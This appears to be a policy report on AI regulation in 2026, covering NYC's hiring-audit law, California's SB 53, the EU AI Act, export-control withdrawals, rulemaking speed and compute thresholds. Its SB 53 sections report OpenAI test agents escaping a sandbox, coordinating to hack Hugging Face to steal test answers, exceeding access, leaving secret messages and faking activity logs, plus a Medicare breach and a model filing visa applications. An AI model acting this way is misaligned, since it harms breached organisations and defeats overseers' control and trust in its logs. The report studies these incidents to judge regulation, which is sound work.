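New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A summary by the comptroller's office, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed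 nothing.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the department caught one breach in 17, the heaviest fine would cost an offender about $88 a day on average. The actual average was much lower because the department never reviewed most employers.

The audits that employers did publish are hard to compare. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected published audits for their auditing firm. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), reports problems with the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic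 groups.

The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Illinois's rule depends less on what employers choose to publish. Since January 2026, the state has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of AI use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An Illinois employer therefore can't make a biased tool lawful by publishing an audit of it, though rejected applicants still need to learn that the employer used AI.

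### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its scope is harder to dispute than Local Law 144's because it depends mainly on a numerical threshold. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, the law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

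| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish one with each new model; large developers add a summary of their risk assessments |
| Internal-use report | Large developers | Regularly send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
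| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Do not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law; large developers also provide an anonymous channel |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where it should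 require verified compliance.

The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident and internal-use reports. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so companies would not necessarily have to report everything twice under a future federal law.

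Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's AI law reduced the number of people its whistleblower protection covers. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI is still legal.

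### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and mainly requires it to follow the plan and be honest about it.

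In September the group made a similar complaint about Astra, a more powerful OpenAI model. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Both accusations depend on promises that OpenAI itself wrote. SB 53 gave those promises legal force, so a watchdog that finds a broken one can now report it to the attorney general as well as the press. But the February dispute shows how an ambiguous framework protects the company that wrote it. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

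### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

The first serious test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

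About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

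SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. The last two columns show how these definitions apply to what OpenAI and others have made public.

| Reportable incident | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No | No |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | No: limited damage | No: minor direct effects |
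| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Control lost, but no injuries | Control apparently lost, but no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not, though few details are public |

A state official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". That reading of the law is reasonable, but others are possible. According to an independent report, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so the escape was arguably outside its purpose. Arnold and Llerena, writing before the independent report came out, think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because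 limited damage to one company is far from mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

Arnold and Llerena also identify a more basic mistake in the definition. A developer often can't tell whether a model meant to deceive it, or how much more likely a catastrophe has become, until somebody has investigated. The law therefore makes a report depend on facts that the report should help to establish. They would instead require a brief report of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. This seems right, since an unnecessary report takes a company a few hours, while a missed one can leave other companies exposed to the same kind of attack.

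Even a wider definition would not have solved Australia's problem, because SB 53 requires developers to report to a Californian agency but not to warn the victim. A separate duty to notify anyone whose systems a model has entered would be simple to write and would apply however severe the incident was.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Without the bill's outside audits, OpenAI decided whether researchers from METR and Redwood Research could investigate, and it set the limits. The researchers could study only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they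 agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to investigate OpenAI. He opened an investigation in August and served the company with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

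His office brought the case under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

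According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two figures may cover different things, but the gap suggests that officials who can demand answers learn more than the public does from voluntary disclosure.

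The subpoena power has limits too. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A company can contest a subpoena for months, whereas a routine report is due on a fixed date, so California would benefit from having both.

### Copies and revisions of the California law

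New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. This makes compliance easier, but an incident that falls outside the definition isn't covered by any of them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials may share from companies' internal-use assessments. A report about a dangerous unreleased model is of little use if the Illinois agency that holds it may not pass it to federal security officials.

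OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring better cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, but it would also benefit from a rule that made its competitors pay for the same precautions.

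On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. He also signed a law on independent bodies that assess AI systems for safety, and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The resulting recommendations, published two months later, go well beyond SB 53. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them:

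- The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training as well as before and after release.
- Developers would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting a model down.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Still, California moved from a disclosure law to a plan for stricter rules in 14 months, which is how supporters of "trust but verify" hoped it would work. But the evidence that prompted the change came mainly from a victim, a voluntary disclosure and outside researchers, not from incident reports under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027, and they may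 contain very little if the definition of an incident stays the same.

### The European Union's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how a model works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

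Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code combines a voluntary framework with enforceable rules, since companies choose whether to sign but the underlying duties bind them either way. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

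The first 26 signatories of the code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

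The code's reporting terms are also wider than California's. Signatories promise to report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach linked to their model, even if nobody has died. That would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But one of the two models in that attack was unreleased, and a developer could cite the Act's exemption for research on models not yet on the market.

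The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the most that California could seek for one violation of SB 53.

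The AI Office's enforcement powers are four months old, and it does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal. It is too early to conclude much from this. The Commission took two years to issue a first fine against X after opening proceedings under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The main visible effect so far is that most leading Western developers accepted a detailed common code before the AI Office could punish anyone.

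### Compulsion without a published rule

The fastest and most forceful government action against an AI model in 2026 relied on export controls rather than an AI law. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July.

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on powerful models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. The government then barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic".

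American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. If a company can't check the nationality of every user, its only practical way to comply may be to withdraw the product from everyone. This is probably why Americans also lost access to Fable under a restriction on foreigners.

The restricted release of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later, also under government pressure, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Commentators with very different politics described the result similarly. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary licensing", and in October an article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as part of a wider preference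 for executive discretion over ordinary rule-making.

The case for acting this way is that it is fast. If officials really believed that a model would help foreign hackers, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. California, by comparison, took four months to sue OpenAI over an attack that had already happened. Secrecy also has a purpose, since publishing a test of hacking ability could show developers how to train a model to pass it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself had argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it calls the system Washington created "arbitrary".

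The government could have kept the test questions secret and still published the procedure. A company needs to know which models the government will review, what kind of danger can lead it to block a model, who decides and how long the decision may take. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that case-by-case interventions without clear rules were creating major uncertainty for the industry.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Withdrawal of 12 June |
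|---|---|---|---|
| Could companies read the rule in advance? | Yes | Yes, with a detailed code | No published standard for blocking a model |
| Who imposes the sanction? | A court, at the attorney general's request | The European Commission | The Commerce Department |
| How can a company contest it? | It defends itself in court before any fine | It replies to the Commission before any fine, and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice | With difficulty: the usual review of agency decisions does not apply |
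| Heaviest sanction | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue, or removal from the market | Immediate loss of the product |

A sanction does more for safety when companies can predict what will trigger it, just as a threat to legislate works only if companies can avert it. Suppose that blocking a model would cost its developer $1 billion and that extra security would cost $50 million. If a published standard lets the company cut the chance of a block from 20% to 5% by adding the security, it saves an expected $150 million, three times what the security costs. If officials might block the model for reasons the company can't foresee, the company can't tell whether the extra security would help.

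A right of appeal makes officials justify their orders, and other developers learn from each ruling what the government can and can't do. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review because it designed them for foreign policy and national security. That exemption may be sensible for missile parts bound for a hostile country, but it is harder to justify when an order takes a widely used product away from customers at home.

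The appeal also has to be quick. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, when an ordinary lawsuit would hardly have begun. A rapid hearing like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would suit such cases better.

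## Can rules keep pace with AI?

The June order against Anthropic took effect immediately because the Commerce Department already had the power to issue it. But governments need years to write most new rules, and a common argument against them is that AI will have changed too much by the time they apply. Some parts of AI law go out of date much faster than others, depending on what they refer to.

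### How long a federal rule takes

An American agency that wants to make an important rule normally has to:

1. gather evidence and estimate the rule's costs and benefits;
2. send a draft to the White House, which has 90 days to review it and can take longer;
3. publish the proposal and invite comments, usually for up to 60 days;
4. answer the significant comments and revise the rule;
5. send it back to the White House for up to another 90 days;
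6. publish the final rule and, for a major one, wait 60 days before it takes effect.

The reviews, the comment period and the final wait add up to about 300 days. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules. They took about four years on average from the start of work to publication, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The rest of that time goes on evidence, drafting and argument. Workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took even longer, averaging more than seven years, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

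Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee were more optimistic in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). They examined rules from all active federal agencies between 1983 and 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly. But they measured time from the published proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation, and they counted minor rules as well as major ones. A first set of rules for frontier AI would be major and would start with little preparation, so GAO's four years is probably the better guide.

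Agencies can write rules faster if Congress lets them. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, often because of an emergency or an instruction from Congress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. That is well short of 300 days, so the regulator would probably miss the deadline unless the law also excused it from some of the rulemaking steps.

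### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by use; software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk. A model with many uses had no obvious place in this scheme. In 2023, as CSIS puts it, the EU "scrambled" to change the text, and negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models.

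The duties on general-purpose models were added late but took effect first, in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties, which had been in the plan from the beginning, were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, has moved them to December 2027, according to *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now August 2028, a year later than before.

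The main reason was a lack of technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on the code of practice, which took about ten months to draft. Following the code does not give companies a legal presumption that they comply, which only an official standard provides.

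*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the high-risk rules are too demanding, that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has only delayed the problem. If so, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027, and the EU may well postpone the rules again.

### Colorado

Colorado's experience shows that a legislature can pass an AI law quickly and still take years to put it into effect. The state's AI Act of 2024, on discrimination by software that helps make decisions about jobs, loans and housing, was signed about five weeks after it was introduced. The governor signed it with misgivings and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's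 AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the replacement as narrower and notes that the original never took effect.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state published interim draft rules in October and expected to finish them shortly before that date. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 more months. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw notes is not binding. The Chamber speaks for the companies that would have to comply, but it's fair to object to rules that arrive a few weeks before the deadline. The date may also slip because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April. Mills (2026), in *Colorado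 AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended.

### Rules and releases compared

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2026, GPT-5.6 in limited form in late June and Astra by September. That is roughly one leading model every three and a half months. The last column uses this pace to convert each period into a number of models.

| Measure | Period | Time | Models released meanwhile |
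|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Charter to end of mandate | 120 days | 1 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction to first duties | 12 months | 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Enactment to most duties | 18 months | 5 |
| Colorado's AI law | First bill to planned start | 2 years 9 months | 9 |
| Average federal rule in GAO's sample | Start of work to publication | 4 years | 14 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Proposal of the Act to first duties | 4 years 3 months | 15 |
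| EU high-risk duties | Proposal of the Act to first duties | 6 years 7 months | 23 |

The SAFE figure leaves out the time Congress needs to pass the bill, which nobody can predict. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of its duties would begin in December 2028.

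Five new models in 18 months is a weaker case against SAFE's timetable than it seems, because a new model doesn't make every rule obsolete. Duties to report break-ins, protect whistleblowers and guard model weights against theft apply equally to old and new models. The public is still unprotected during the delay, however. SB 53 is the exception in the table partly because it could start without an agency first writing detailed rules.

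### Thresholds in training compute

The test for which models are covered is the part of frontier AI law that goes out of date fastest. Most such laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set it at 10²⁶, and the federal drafts have followed them.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

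Legislators had good reasons to choose training compute as the measure, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute tends to produce a more capable model. A developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and an outsider can check the figure against the hardware. A high threshold also leaves out small companies, because that much computing is expensive. When President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold, no known model had crossed it, so it was meant for the next generation. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

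Better training methods make compute thresholds a weaker filter. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. Performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but even with a halving time of 14 months, the slow end of the paper's range, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same rate.

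This has already happened with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. V3's training run used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption and a thirtieth of California's threshold.

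Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computation used when somebody runs a model. A model that works on a question for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, performs better without any more training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that developers could often train with a tenth of the compute and make up the lost performance by using 10 to 100 times more each time the model runs. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might then perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but only the second would count as a frontier model in California. The developer may not know in advance how much computation its customers will buy. The number of copies matters too, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

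The thresholds still cover the leading companies, because those companies keep using more compute. They miss companies that match last year's abilities with less compute. This hardly matters for dangers that only the newest models pose, but it matters a lot for help with biological weapons, because a model that can give such help is no safer for being a year behind. A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations.

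### Moving the threshold

The obvious remedy is to let somebody update the threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, made this one of its main recommendations to California's expert group. It suggested naming a capable body for the task, giving it enough information and expertise, requiring periodic reviews, and stating the law's purpose so that the body knows what the threshold is for.

The EU went furthest in making its rules adaptable. The Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk without new legislation, although Parliament or the member states can object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

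An American agency with the power to change the compute threshold would still have to go through rulemaking, which GAO found takes about four years on average. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in that time, so the agency would finish with a badly outdated number. Congress could exempt updates from most of the rulemaking steps, or let each new threshold take effect unless Congress rejects it, as with base closures. Companies would then have less warning and less chance to argue. A careless agency could also lower the threshold until it covered university laboratories.

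Another option is to base coverage on something other than compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose covering companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, regardless of the size of any one model. Spending is easy to audit and does not shrink when training becomes more efficient. The federal draft that preceded FRONTIER used revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, but a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. FRONTIER switched to spending for its higher tiers, but according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it still defines a frontier developer by the 10²⁶ compute threshold, so a company that spends billions on models just below that threshold would have no obligations.

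### Plans that companies update themselves

Management-based rules need much less updating, because the company revises its plan when its technology changes and the law stays the same. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer drew on food safety, chemical accidents and pollution to work out when such rules suit a problem. They concluded that it depends on how similar the companies are and whether the government can measure what they achieve.

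| | Companies are much alike | Companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Government can measure results | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| Government cannot measure results | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right. Nobody can measure how close a laboratory came to a catastrophe last year, and laboratories use different methods and change them with every model. A prescriptive rule would fit one company's current model at best.

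Coglianese and Lazer add that companies plan well when their own interests overlap with the public's. A food company, for example, loses customers if its products make them sick. When interests diverge, the regulator must tell a serious plan from paperwork, which takes expertise it may not have.

The best evidence on whether planning requirements work comes from American factories. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied about 31,000 plants during a period when 14 states began requiring plans to reduce toxic chemicals. Plants subject to the requirement cut their releases by nearly 30% more than others, but the advantage faded after about six years, perhaps because they ran out of cheap improvements. Six years is a long time in AI, so the fading matters less there than the quality of the first plans.

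### Borrowed standards

A law can also require companies to follow a standard that engineers maintain elsewhere. But an American federal agency may incorporate only a particular edition of a standard, and that edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule, even if the standards body has published a new one. The federal workplace rule on flammable liquids, for example, draws on a fire code from 1969.

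If Congress required companies to follow the latest edition of a standard, a private committee, perhaps with several AI companies on it, could change everyone's legal duties without any official agreeing. A better compromise is the direct final rule, under which an agency announces that it will adopt the new edition on a set date unless somebody objects. Uncontroversial updates take a few months, and disputed ones go through the full rulemaking procedure. Neither approach helps if the standard has not been written yet, a problem the EU has already faced.

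### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause makes it easier to pass a rule before the evidence is complete, since a mistake will not last for ever, but it may not lead to a better rule. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and when that provision next expired, in June 2015, Congress ended the practice. The expiry date forced a vote each time, but Congress changed course only after the bulk collection became public. An AI law with a sunset clause should therefore require companies to produce evidence, or legislators will probably just renew it.

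Useful laws can lapse by accident. A 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, but it expired on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until January. The draft federal AI bill of June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

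That draft's override of state AI laws would have lasted three years, and Roll Call reports that CAISI's authorities would also have ended three years after enactment. If Congress had failed to agree on anything by then, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal testers lost theirs. A sunset clause works better if both sides want to keep what expires, since both then have a reason to negotiate.

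Compulsory reviews without an expiry date are weaker. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), GAO examined more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to changes more often, presumably because officials picked rules they already suspected were faulty.

### Emergency orders

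Emergency powers are the fastest remedy, and they stay current because a power to stop an imminent catastrophe does not depend on how a model works. SAFE's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, long before the duties it imposes. FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, so the government could act before a release.

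However, courts often block such orders. The federal workplace safety agency can issue a temporary standard without inviting comments if workers face grave danger. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked four entirely and another in part. In November 2021 it used the power to make large employers require vaccination or testing for Covid-19, and the Supreme Court blocked the requirement ten weeks later. The agency had the most trouble when it could not show that the danger was grave enough or that Congress had meant the power to reach so far. An AI regulator would need test results ready before an emergency, which is another reason to start testing early. And since each order would cover only one model, an agency that relied on orders would make policy case by case, as Washington did in the summer of 2026.

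### Are softer instruments faster?

Voluntary terms can change quickly. Anthropic revised its safety policy four times between October 2024 and April 2026, and the parties to the White House accord added dates after nine weeks. But some of Anthropic's revisions weakened the policy, and the public benefits little from speed if a company uses it to drop a promise.

Other voluntary terms hardly change. The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking kept its undemanding tests. A government rule issued in 2024 set much stricter ones, but no carmaker has to meet them yet. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028, which is no quicker than a typical federal rule. The administration has not published its testing framework, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it changes. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models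 the framework covers among the things the public does not know.

Terms change fast when only a few people can change them and those people want to. This is often the case for a single company's policy, but less so for an agreement among 20 competitors, who have little reason to reopen terms they can all meet comfortably.

Study bodies also vary in how well they keep pace. The *International AI Safety Report* comes out every year, while the 2024 House task force reported only once. In its first week, Stan reports, the Super Intelligence Force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and it quickly responded with a warning to the industry. Its mandate expires in February 2027, and so far nobody is responsible for updating any recommendations it makes.
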